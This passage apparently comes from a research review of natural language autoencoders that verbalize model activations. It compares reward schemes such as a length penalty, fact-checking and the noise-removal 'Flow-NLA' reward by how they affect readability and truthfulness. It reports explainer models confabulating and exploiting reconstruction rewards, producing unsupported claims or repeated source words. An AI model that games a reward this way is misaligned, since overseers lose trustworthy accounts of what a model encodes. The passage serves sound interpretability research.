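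Much larger penalties made the explanations short but useless. At $\lambda = 0.03$, they usually repeated a few words from the end of the source text, and a few were empty. This repetition helps to recover the activation, but a person who has the text learns nothing from it. The experiment does show that an explainer can become more concise with almost no loss of FVE, so mild pressure for readability need not reduce fidelity much. A preference for short explanations among human raters might have a similar effect if the developer kept the reconstruction reward. The experiment didn't test whether the shorter explanations were more truthful.

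### A reward that improved both

Few experiments so far have measured truth and writing quality separately. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used three judges to do this in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The first answered questions using only the explanation, to test how informative it was. The second checked the explanation's claims against the source. The third read the explanation alone and counted writing defects, such as unclear wording, contradictions and repetition.

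They first trained ordinary NLAs for three open models. As FVE rose, the explanations became more informative but also had more unsupported claims and writing defects. This agrees with the decline in truthfulness that *how robust are natural language autoencoders* found for Qwen, but not with the flat rate in the Claude NLAs. In these runs, readability and truthfulness got worse together instead of trading off.

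Lek and colleagues then replaced the reconstruction reward. An ordinary reconstructor gives a single best guess at the activation. If the activation and the guess both have length 1, the smallest possible average error for an explanation $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that could have produced that explanation. Information that doesn't change this average therefore earns nothing.

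Suppose four equally likely activations point up, down, left and right. An explanation that rules out up and down is informative, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the error is 2 with or without it. Similarly, if strong praise and strong criticism were opposite directions, an explanation that a review was "strongly opinionated" might earn no reward.

The new method, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove it using the explanation. The verbalizer's reward is higher when the explanation makes noise removal more accurate across a range of noise levels. This reward approximates how probable the real activation is, given the explanation. In the example, ruling out two of the four directions doubles the probability of the correct one from 1/4 to 1/2, which raises the reward by about $\log 2$.

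| Target model | Reward | Accuracy on questions about the text | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary reconstruction | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary reconstruction | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary reconstruction | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
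| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported claims and fewer writing defects, and it was about as informative. It was slightly worse for predicting the model's behavior in two of the three models. Most claims were still unsupported, and writing defects still increased during training, though more slowly. The example with four directions shows that the new reward can recognize more information, but it doesn't explain why false claims became rarer. Lek and colleagues also caution that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the improvements to the reward alone.

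### Comparing the results

| Experiment | Source of the reward | Readability | Truth | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Answers recovered from the text, plus name matching | Heavy repetition up from 1.5% to 36.6% | Gist and detail up, patients' age and sex down | Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1-mini and fixed rules |
| He and colleagues | Strongest activation among generated texts | Not measured | Descriptions predict activations better | Activations, language models and three people |
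| Fact-checking reward | Names and numbers found in the source | Not measured separately | Matches up from 0.124 to 0.417 | String matching and ten model judges |
| Length penalty | Reconstruction minus a charge per token | About 40% shorter | Not measured, FVE down 0.015 | The reconstructor |
| Bazzani and Mossing, last 50 steps | Reconstruction plus a judge with the source | Slightly vaguer | More checkable claims correct | Claude Opus 4.8 |
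| Lek and colleagues | Noise removal | Fewer defects than with ordinary reconstruction | Fewer unsupported claims than with ordinary reconstruction | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

Only Zhao and colleagues found readability and accuracy clearly moving in opposite directions, and readability got worse. With Flow-NLA, both were better than under ordinary reconstruction. These results make it unlikely that readable explanations have to be less faithful. They don't show how training on human ratings would affect faithfulness, because a rater might not notice or value the information that these rewards measure.

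Researchers could start by testing this on Zhao and colleagues' inverters, showing people texts from before and after DPO, first without the source and then with it. If people without the source preferred the cleaner but less informative texts, tuning on their ratings would probably undo some of the gain in accuracy. If their preference reversed once they could read the source, developers would have a reason to show it to raters.
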